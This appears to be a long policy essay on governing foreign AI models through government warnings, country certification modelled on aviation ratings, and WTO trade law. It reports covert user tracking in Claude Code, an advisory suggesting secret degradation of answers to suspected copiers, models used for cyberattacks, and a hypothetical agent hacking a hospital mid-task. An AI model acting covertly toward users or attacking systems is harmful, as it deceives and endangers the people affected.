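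A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking can't have caused the low number of downloads, because the figure comes from that evaluation.

In October 2025, soon after the DeepSeek evaluation, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). CAISI's warning had not covered Qwen. A warning about one Chinese developer may only lead customers to choose another.

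Ignoring a warning can also be a reasonable business decision. Suppose a company saves $8 million a year by using a free model, and the warning persuades it that the model adds a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 million breach. The added risk has an expected cost of $1 million a year, which is less than the savings, so the company keeps the model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms were turning to Chinese models because they were low-cost, customisable and close to frontier performance, and that the United States had no open-weight model that matched them on price and performance. It also found that much of this use is hard to track, which makes the effect of any warning hard to measure.

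Congress has tried to make Chinese models more troublesome for buyers. Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 29 April 2026 the two House committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, to explain their use of Chinese models and their contacts with the suppliers. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) announced a similar letter to DoorDash, in which the chairmen accepted that such models could be cheaper and easier to customise. Answering Congress takes lawyers and brings bad publicity, mostly for the American buyers rather than the Chinese developers, so other companies may avoid Chinese models.

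### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

At the start of July 2026, posts on Reddit and GitHub accused Anthropic of hiding a tracking device in Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to the Reddit post, quoted in Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations*, the software checked whether a user was connecting through a proxy and, if so, secretly altered the instructions sent to the model to show whether the user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory.

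Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, confirmed on 1 July that the feature existed. He described it as an experiment that Anthropic had launched in March to stop unauthorised resellers and protect its models from distillation. He said the company now had stronger defences and would remove the feature in the next day's release.

Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code anyway, effective 10 July. Shen (2026) reported the decision on 3 July in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*. Alibaba's notice cited "back-door risks" and listed Claude Code as high-risk software. The company recommended its own coding agent, Qoder, instead, according to Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

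This warning had a specific finding, an admission from the developer and a ready alternative. But Alibaba sells the alternative, and in June Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba was copying Claude. Outlook Business says that accusation sent Alibaba's shares down. "Back door" usually means a hidden way for outsiders to get into a system, but the reports describe covert identification of users. The ban took effect after the date on which Anthropic had promised to remove the code, so the repair did not regain Alibaba's approval.

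The ban probably cost Anthropic little directly, and it helped keep Chinese companies off Anthropic's models. The covert tracking could do more harm among paying customers elsewhere, who may wonder what else the software reports.

Chinese readers have similar reasons to distrust American warnings. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) contains a translation of a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, introduced by the editors of Beijing Cultural Review. The editors say that American hawks are using these "security threats" to lobby for the suppression of China, and that they don't want Chinese companies to displace American ones. Companies in either country are unlikely to change a product because the other country has criticised it, unless customers in third countries find the criticism convincing.

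### The advisory on copying

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

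MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* describes how the advisory asked American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. The advisory did not warn the public that the Chinese models were unsafe to use. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the agencies credited distillation with narrowing the gap with American models and cutting the Chinese companies' costs. A buyer could take that as a recommendation, since it implies that a Chinese model offers some of Claude's abilities for much less money.

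If American developers follow the advisory, Chinese developers will have a harder time training their next models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen from between three and six months to about nine. But it attributed this to chip restrictions as well as better defences against copying, and Anthropic had its own commercial reasons to improve its defences, so nobody can tell how much the advisory contributed. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

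The recommended defence could also hurt innocent customers. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggested that developers could send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. One warning sign is heavy use around the clock, which an ordinary company's automated software might also produce. A company wrongly suspected for this reason would pay for worse answers and could not object, because it would not know it was under suspicion.

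### What grey-listing does to a country

The best-measured example of a warning that forbids nothing comes from banking. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. The FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to customers from those countries, but many do so, or refuse the business, because they risk heavy fines if they handle criminal money. EU law also requires some banks to apply extra checks for countries on the EU's own list, which largely follows the FATF's.

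Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that gray-listing reduces foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of national output. They also estimated falls of 3.0 percent of output for direct investment, 2.9 percent for shares and bonds, and 3.6 percent for other investment, such as bank loans. These three figures don't add up to 7.6 because each was calculated separately.

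Countries with poor controls often have other problems that put investors off. To account for these, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which of many possible factors to adjust for in data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. This is better than choosing the factors by hand, but the method can't adjust for anything missing from the data, such as a corruption scandal that alarmed investors and the FATF at the same time.

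Other studies found much smaller effects. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) examined international payment messages between banks for the Center for Global Development. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change, and there was little evidence of an effect on trade. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general stigma effect of FATF blacklisting on capital flows. The United Arab Emirates attracted more direct investment in 2023, while it was on the grey list, than in 2022. The 7.6 percent estimate is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, though these studies measure different things and so don't refute it.

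FATF listing does seem to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted ones. Passing a law is easier than enforcing it, but the FATF also agrees an action plan with each listed country and sends inspectors before removing it from the list, whereas CAISI gave DeepSeek no such plan.

An AI warning would probably have less effect than grey-listing, even with a plan. A large bank has reason to be cautious because it earns little from a small country and could pay a huge fine for one bad customer. A startup that uses a free Chinese model has less reason to be cautious because it saves money every day and may never face a penalty.

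### Warnings that help attackers or hurt innocent companies

Criminals may want a model for the same flaws that lead a bank to reject it. CAISI's finding that R1-0528 answered 94 percent of malicious requests gives buyers a reason to avoid the model, but it also points attackers to it. A warning to buyers would not have deterred the intruder who, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

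UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights, that the model had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. They concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if directed to and given initial access. The report gave security teams a few days' notice, but it also showed anyone looking for a free attack tool that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards had not got in the way.

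Silence would not have helped much, because skilled attackers can test a model themselves. An agency can reduce the risk by publishing how serious the danger is and what defenders should do, but not the prompts and methods that produced the attack.

Even a fairly accurate test can produce many false warnings when most models are safe. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test correctly flags nine of them but also wrongly flags nine of the 90 safe ones. The agency would then issue 18 warnings, half of them about safe models. If it issued warnings only about models that also failed a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, it would issue about nine, and roughly eight of those would be about dangerous models. However, users of the dangerous models would remain exposed while the second test ran.

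The CNAS report translated by Huxiu recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major release. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, and the British and American institutes needed a week for a partial assessment of K3. A three-day deadline would leave little time for a second test or for the developer to reply. Even an assessment that met the deadline would come too late to stop the first downloads of an open-weight model.

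A wrongly accused company also needs a way to appeal. In March 2022, Germany's cybersecurity agency advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software because of concerns about the company's home state, Russia. The US Commerce Department later gave much the same reason for its ban. The German agency did not claim to have found a fault in the software, so Kaspersky could not have cleared itself by repairing it. Kaspersky challenged the warning in court and lost, but the agency had to defend its reasons before a judge.

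## Penalising a whole country through certification

Germany's warning about Kaspersky concerned the company's home state but harmed the company. A sender can also target the state itself, for example because the state licensed the developer, failed to oversee it, or refused to act when other governments complained.

### When a state answers for a private release

A state is not normally responsible in international law for what a private company does. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main exceptions in 2001. A company's act counts as the state's if the company is exercising governmental authority or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own. A licence to sell a chatbot meets none of these conditions, because permitting an activity is different from directing it. But if a ministry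 told a developer to use its agent to break into a foreign network, the state would be responsible for the break-in.

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. That principle is the basis of the duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable effort rather than success. A state breaches the duty only if it knew or should have known of the danger and could have done something about it. Governments disagree about how far the duty covers computer networks. Britain said in 2021 that state practice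 did not yet support a specific rule for cyberspace.

Australia would have struggled to make this case against the United States over the Medicare breach. OpenAI recorded the incident almost two months late, so Australia would have had to show that American officials should have known about a risk that the company had missed. The case would be stronger if Australia had complained, the US government had ignored the complaint, and a similar agent had then done the same.

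Responsibility is even harder to assign when several countries are involved. Suppose a Canadian company trains an agent, a data centre in Ireland runs it, and a customer in Brazil gives it a task. While doing the task, the agent hacks into a hospital in Kenya. Canada could have required better testing, Ireland could have had the servers switched off, and Brazil could have supervised the customer. Each country could plausibly claim that another was better placed to prevent the hack.

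Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem in a draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that is much smarter than humans. Their draft makes each state responsible for stopping any part of a banned project that takes place in its jurisdiction, including funding, hosting and the supply of chips. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, none of the three states could excuse itself by blaming the others. However, the rule covers prohibited research, not harm from products already on sale.

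### Certifying countries instead of companies

Certification avoids most of these disputes because the certifier judges how well a country supervises its developers, not who caused a particular incident. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the countries that meet them. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them.

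Their sample standards would require countries to issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence for any model that takes more than about 10^24 computing operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies that train models on a large scale would need a general licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

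The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone, so its members would enforce its decisions through their own trade laws. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, which would require them to trace the AI inside the goods. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

National regulators would supervise their own developers, so leading companies would not have to show their trade secrets to international inspectors. A country without an adequate regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would have to impose any penalties itself. A few major countries could start the organisation and let others join later, according to Trager, Kreps and Harack in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

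Members of such a club would be tempted to leave enforcement to each other. Suppose one member saves $100 million a year by buying cheap AI products from an uncertified country. If nobody punishes that member, it will keep buying and others will copy it, until the ban puts no pressure on anyone.

Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement of the ban a condition of certification. The member that keeps buying would lose its own certificate, and the others would have to ban its products. If it sells them $2 billion of AI products a year, it would risk those sales to save $100 million. The other members would have a reason to shut it out because they would otherwise lose their certificates too. Members would enforce the ban by default unless they acted together to avoid it.

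This works only if the IAIO is willing to withdraw certificates. Withdrawing one from a small member would be easy, but withdrawing one from a member that buys a third of everyone's exports would hurt all the others, some of which would sit on the IAIO's board. Trager and colleagues point out that similar requirements have worked well in some maritime regulation, but accept that this one would make the agreement harder to launch, and that the departure of a key market could start a cascade that weakens or destroys the agreement.

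### What aviation ratings have achieved

Trager and colleagues took much of this design from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but each government decides which foreign airlines may land. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also assessed countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It rates each country's oversight rather than individual airlines, placing countries that meet ICAO standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. In 2009, 79 countries were in Category 1 and 22 were in Category 2 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009).

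A Category 2 rating is milder than the ban on operating in the United States that Trager and colleagues write the FAA can impose on a non-compliant country's airlines. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines that already fly to the United States may continue at current levels under closer surveillance but may not expand or change their services. Airlines that don't yet fly there may not start. Both groups can get around these limits by leasing aircraft with crew from an American airline or from an authorised airline in a Category 1 country.

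Mexico was in Category 2 for more than two years. The FAA announced the downgrade on 25 May 2021 and barred American airlines from selling seats under their own names on Mexican-operated flights (*Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, 2021). According to Skift (2023), Aeromexico could not fly its newly delivered planes to the United States, and its rival Volaris had to put new routes on hold.

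Estimates of the cost differ widely. Mexico Business News' *Mexico’s Category 2 Safety Rating Continues to Harm Aviation* put Mexican airlines' losses at nearly $460 million, while the head of the country's air transport chamber told Skift in June 2023 that the damage exceeded $1 billion. The pandemic makes both figures hard to check. Mexican airlines' share of international traffic had already fallen before the downgrade, from 31.8 percent in 2019 to 22.3 percent in the first four months of 2021. A year later it had recovered slightly, to 24.6 percent, though the downgrade may have slowed the recovery.

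Mexico returned to Category 1 on 14 September 2023. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) describes more than two years of joint work, in which the FAA repeatedly sent experts to help Mexico's regulator fix the problems. The FAA also downgraded Malaysia in 2019. Malaysia had regained its rating by November 2022, when it described the experience to other regulators in the region in ICAO's *The Restoration of Malaysia’s Air Safety Rating to Category 1* (2022). The penalty gave both governments a reason to improve, but Mexico also had a great deal of technical help, so the penalty was not the only cause of its recovery.

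Europe's experience is less encouraging. The EU bans unsafe airlines individually, and can ban all of a country's airlines if the national regulator is inadequate. The Flight Safety Foundation reported bans on all airlines from 16 countries in late 2017. *EU updates Air Safety List* (European Commission, 2024) lists 15 countries with inadequate oversight, and *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means* (Wood, 2026) lists 16. Some countries, including Indonesia in 2018, have improved enough to leave the list, but others have replaced them.

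A banned airline can still fly at home and to countries outside the EU (Traficom, *EU-imposed operating bans in air transport*), so a country with few European routes has little to lose. The European Commission (2019) concluded that the benefits of the EU's list of banned airlines outweigh its costs. According to Airport Technology, the Commission also says the list motivates countries to fix problems before they face a ban. That is plausible, but the Commission was judging its own policy.

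### An aircraft must land, but a model need not

Inspectors can examine a foreign aircraft at the airport and stop it from taking off again. To enforce the ban on hosted models, members would have to rely on blocking services and checking companies, and some use would still get through. The ban would put even less pressure on a country whose developers give their models away.

It is also easier to tell which country is responsible for an airline than for an AI developer, because one government issues the airline's operating certificate. A developer can have its headquarters in one country and train its models in another. Certification would still have worked if the developer moved its training to a certified country with a competent regulator, even if its home state changed nothing, but a developer that moved only the paperwork would have evaded the rule.

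Aviation regulators also know more about what makes their industry safe. An AI certifier can check whether a regulator has enough staff and whether developers file their reports, but it can't be sure that the models are safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current tests can't certify a model as safe. A country could therefore meet every standard, and its developers could still release a dangerous model.

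AI certification could include an exception like the one for leasing in aviation. A developer from an uncertified country might sell its model through a company in a certified country that tested and hosted it. The import standard proposed by Trager and colleagues would not allow this, because it requires members to admit only AI trained in certified countries. An exception would spare careful developers from being penalised for their government's failures, but it would also give them less reason to press their government to improve.

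### How large the coalition has to be

An uncertified country can compare the exports it would lose with the cost of certification. Suppose, hypothetically, that it exports $10 billion of AI products and services a year, and that certification would cost its AI industry 12 percent of revenue through extra testing and slower releases. The 12 percent applies to home sales as well as exports, because the regulator would supervise the whole industry. Certification would therefore cost $1.5 billion a year if home sales are $2.5 billion, and $6 billion a year if they are $40 billion.

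| Share of exports the coalition buys | Exports lost each year | Country with $2.5 billion in home sales | Country with $40 billion in home sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | Better off certified | Better off outside |
| 50% | $5 billion | Better off certified | Better off outside |
| 80% | $8 billion | Better off certified | Better off certified |

In general, certification is worthwhile if

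s × X > c × (X + H)

Here s is the share of exports that the coalition buys, X is total exports, H is home sales, and c is the cost of certification as a share of revenue. The country with the small home market would seek certification once the coalition bought more than 15 percent of its exports, while the country with the large home market would do so only above 60 percent. A country whose home sales were more than about 7.3 times its exports would not seek certification even if the coalition bought all its exports.

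These results overstate the coalition's leverage because they ignore leakage and savings on computing. If 30 percent of the banned trade continued, a coalition that bought 80 percent of exports would take away only $5.6 billion, too little to persuade the country with the large home market.

By the same arithmetic, one member's departure can lead others to leave. Suppose that country gets certified because the coalition buys 80 percent of its exports. If a member that buys 30 percent of them leaves, the coalition's share falls to 50 percent, and the country is better off leaving too.

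Chip denial can put more pressure on a country with a large home market because it also affects sales there. If a chip shortage cost that country 5 percent of its AI revenue, or $2.5 billion a year, a coalition that bought half its exports could threaten a total loss of $7.5 billion. Certification would then be cheaper. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machinery they need. Even a small coalition could deny chips if it included the right countries.

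The threat of withholding chips works only if the country would get them by complying. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, so China could meet every safety standard and still face the existing American restrictions. The threat would also weaken if long-lasting restrictions helped the country's own chipmakers grow.

### Enforcement in later treaty proposals

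Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international AI agreements and considered trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives to join. Steven Hoffman and others found that treaties were more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included ways to enforce them, and both Scholefield and colleagues and Trager and colleagues cite this research. But the treaty Scholefield and colleagues propose leaves enforcement to its member countries, which would have to pause development of any model that public safety institutes judged too risky. They think the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

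Scher and colleagues propose much stronger measures because they believe that superintelligent AI built anywhere could lead to human extinction. They would ban training above 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. They estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that much. Members of the agreement would deny chips and chipmaking equipment mainly to countries outside it.

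The United States and China would initially make up the executive council. If it found a violation, the council could require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Except in emergencies, members would try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans before using force. As a last resort, they could sabotage AI development through cyberattacks, seize chips or launch military strikes on data centres. A government that used force would have to state publicly what would make it stop, which would be a useful rule for economic sanctions too.

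A halt on superintelligence has to cover every country with enough chips to build it, whereas a trade club can work with a few holdouts. Sanctions between states fail too often to stop every holdout, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want force available as well.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks economic pressure, diplomacy or the threat of force might be enough to manage a small number of uncooperative states. But he warns that enough untracked chips in those states could make control infeasible. He cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Economic pressure that delays an uncooperative state today may therefore do little a few years later, when that state needs far fewer chips.

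The executive council could order a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site only by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block an inspection of its own data centres. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services and the threat of leaving the agreement.

### Objections to penalising countries

A certification scheme would be hard to enforce if the United States stayed out, because it has a large home market and develops many of the leading models. Members would have to ban products that contain American AI, including software their own companies depend on. They would probably make so many exceptions that the ban would put little pressure on Washington. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might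 persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give them considerable influence over the standards for their own developers.

Governments could also use certification to hurt rivals or help their own companies. American airlines gained market share while Mexico was in Category 2, according to AirInsight. That doesn't show that the FAA acted for their benefit, since it applied ICAO standards rather than its own and helped Mexico regain its rating, and American airlines lost some ticket sales because of the downgrade. Still, gains like these could give a country reason to distrust a rating from a commercial competitor.

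Safety and politics can be hard to separate even in aviation. The European Commission attributes its ban on 22 Russian airlines to serious safety deficiencies, but the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI certifier would probably face more suspicion because its standards would be newer and leave more to judgment. Trager and colleagues would let countries run their own certification programmes alongside the IAIO, as the FAA does alongside ICAO. A government could then shut out a country that the IAIO had approved.

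Poorer countries could suffer even though few dangerous models come from them. For example, if Ghana had not yet set up an AI regulator, a Ghanaian company that retrains an open-weight model to advise farmers could lose its European customers, and a Ghanaian university might be unable to buy chips. This would be unfair, but a whole-country penalty works partly by giving blameless companies a reason to press their government to act.

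The IAIO's monitoring service would reduce the cost of certification for such countries, and richer members could help further. Trager and colleagues describe how experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials in Kyrgyzstan after ICAO audited the country in 2016. A 2025 EU regulation mentions technical assistance to countries under a European flight ban. The IAIO could also require less of countries that pose little risk. A country with no large data centres and no company that trains large models has almost nothing to license, so a short check should be enough to certify it.

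## Trade law, retaliation and dependence on the target

Service blocks, import bans and certification schemes all restrict trade, and the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to restrict each other's trade only in certain ways. A government that penalises an unsafe foreign model may therefore have to justify the penalty to a WTO panel. The developer's home state may retaliate with tariffs whatever the panel decides. The government's own economy may also depend more on the model than the developer depends on customers in that country.

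### Which trade rules cover a model

Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a blocked developer has to persuade its home state to bring one. Which rules apply depends on whether the product is a good or a service.

A robot that contains AI is a good, so the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers it. GATT forbids most import bans and requires members to treat imports no worse than similar domestic products. A government that bans a foreign robot but allows an equivalent domestic one therefore needs a GATT exception.

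A hosted model is almost certainly a service, because users receive only its answers. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), each member lists the sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers and any limits it keeps. A member that has opened data processing without limits probably can't block a foreign chatbot unless an exception applies. If it has listed nothing relevant, it can block all foreign chatbots, but it generally can't admit one country's and refuse another's.

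Most of these lists date from the 1990s, and WTO judges have read them broadly. In 2009 they held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered music distributed online. Trager and colleagues rely on that ruling in an appendix on trade law, but they concede that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all. WTO members are still arguing about how the rules for goods, services and intellectual property apply to digital trade, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

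Trade law is hardest to apply to downloaded weights. Software on a disc is a good, but WTO members have never agreed how to classify the same file when it is downloaded. In 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but that agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026. By May, only 60 members had joined a smaller pact that permanently bans such duties. The others could in principle tax downloads of a foreign model, though a percentage duty on a free file would raise nothing.

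Purchasing exclusions carry less legal risk. Government buying mostly falls outside these agreements unless both countries have joined a separate one on procurement.

### A ban on remote gambling

The closest precedent for a service block is a trade dispute over online betting. Antigua News' *Antigua and Barbuda Urges Swift Resolution as 20-Year WTO Dispute with US* (2023) recounts that Antigua and Barbuda had built an internet gambling industry to replace declining tourism revenue. American law kept that industry out of the world's largest gambling market. Antigua and Barbuda complained to the WTO in March 2003, and the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from dispute panels, ruled in April 2005.

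The judges first had to decide whether the United States had promised to open its gambling market. Its list of commitments included "other recreational services (except sporting)". The US government said it had never meant to include gambling, but the Appellate Body held that the entry covered it.

The WTO judges then asked whether the US ban on remote gambling broke the country's promise to open the sector. The GATS forbids limits on the number of suppliers in a sector that a country has opened, and the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero. American lawmakers could reasonably have thought they were regulating a vice rather than setting a quota. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)*, call the decision controversial and think it matters mainly for how it treated market access.

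The United States did better on the exceptions. The Appellate Body found the laws "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". It also overturned the lower panel's view that the United States should have consulted Antigua first. By the same reasoning, a government does not have to negotiate with a developer's home state before protecting its own residents.

The exceptions also bar a member from applying its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a trade restriction. The United States failed this test because its Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, so it could not show that its ban applied to domestic and foreign companies alike.

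Antigua gained little from winning its case against the United States. The US Trade Representative's case history, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, records that the United States had until April 2006 to comply and that a panel found in March 2007 that it had not. Antigua asked to withhold $3.4 billion a year in trade benefits, but the arbitrator allowed $21 million, which Antigua could withhold by suspending its protection of American intellectual property. The two countries had not settled the case by late 2023.

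### Who judges a security claim

The GATT and the GATS also let a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In 2016 Russia stopped lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing directly from Ukraine into Russia, and banned some of the goods altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked the part of this exception that covers war or another "emergency in international relations". It argued, and the United States agreed, that no panel could review its decision.

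The panel disagreed. Under its report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), judges decide whether an emergency exists, which the panel defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Each state decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and can't relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security one. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain the interest. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect that interest. If it is, the state alone judges whether the measure is necessary.

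Russia won on these terms although it said very little about the emergency, describing it mostly through a hypothetical question about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict.

Other governments have found the test harder to pass. In December 2022, panels rejected American security claims about steel and aluminium tariffs and about origin labels on goods from Hong Kong because the panels did not consider the situations grave enough.

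### The two rulings applied to an unsafe chatbot

Suppose a country that has opened its data-processing sector without limits blocks a foreign chatbot after it repeatedly coaches teenagers in self-harm. Under the gambling ruling, the block counts as a quota of zero, so the government needs an exception, and the GATS has one for measures necessary to protect human life or health.

To judge necessity, a panel would weigh how important the aim is, how much the block contributes to it and how much trade it restricts. It would also ask whether the government could reasonably have done something less restrictive. The developer's home state would suggest age checks, or switching off the harmful function. The government's best answer would be that it had asked for those measures and the developer had refused. Malaysia could say this about its dealings with X before it restricted Grok. The government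 would also have to show that it would block a local chatbot with the same fault.

Now suppose that the government bans every AI product from the developer's home state until that state passes a stricter safety law.

| What a panel would ask | Block on the one chatbot | Ban on all AI from its home state |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure serve a protected aim? | Yes, the health of local teenagers | Doubtful, as most of the products have no known fault |
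| Was a milder measure available? | Not if the developer had refused one | Yes, a block on the faulty chatbot |
| Do similar local products face the same rule? | Yes, if the regulator enforces it at home | No |
| Which exception fits best? | Health | Essential security, if there is an emergency |

Mexico imposed a measure similar to the second ban when it taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, most of which came from the United States. It defended the tax as a way to make the United States honour another trade agreement. In 2006 the Appellate Body held that the GATT exception for enforcing laws did not cover measures to make another country meet its international obligations.

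The security exception would not help much either, because a dispute over a chatbot is not an emergency in international relations. If foreign AI agents repeatedly hacked hospitals and their home state refused to act, the government restricting trade might have a better claim, but it would still need to explain how banning harmless products from that country would protect the hospitals. American rules that target suppliers from a "foreign adversary", such as the connected vehicles rule, discriminate by nationality and would probably need this exception too.

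### Whether certification would be lawful

Trager and colleagues propose that states ban AI products from uncertified countries. This plan looks closer to the second ban than to the first, but they think it would survive a legal challenge. They argue that the risks are serious enough to justify restricting trade, and that members would be following internationally agreed standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers product requirements, favours measures based on such standards. They also think the plan would probably pass the necessity test if the controls worked, and that the exceptions arguably cover how a product was made as well as the product itself.

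This argument does not support a ban on hosted models, because the TBT agreement applies to goods. The agreement also recognises a standard as international only if the body behind it is open to all WTO members, and a small founding club might not be.

The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but objected that it excluded shrimp caught with the right nets just because they came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes that worked as well as its own, and the ban survived a second challenge in 2001. A careful AI developer in an uncertified country could make the same complaint as the shrimp exporters. A certification scheme for AI would be more likely to survive a challenge if it accepted different kinds of oversight that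 achieved the same result and let individual developers prove that their products were safe.

Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that governments can shape AI regulation to benefit local companies, and that such rules could breach trade law. She writes mainly about subsidies, data rules and export controls, but a country that helped write certification standards based on its own industry's practices would invite the same objection.

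### What a ruling is worth without an appeals body

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States, which accuses it of exceeding its powers, blocks appointments to it. The United States did so for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Mail & Guardian reports 25 of these "appeals into the void". One was a US appeal in February against a ruling on its tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

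Some WTO members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) lists China, Brazil and the EU among its founders. It also quotes the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who calls it a myth that the dispute system has stopped working and counts 55 new cases since the paralysis began. A Chinese complaint about a European ban on a Chinese model could therefore end in a binding decision. In a dispute with the United States, which has not joined the arrangement, the losing side could still prevent a binding decision by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases.

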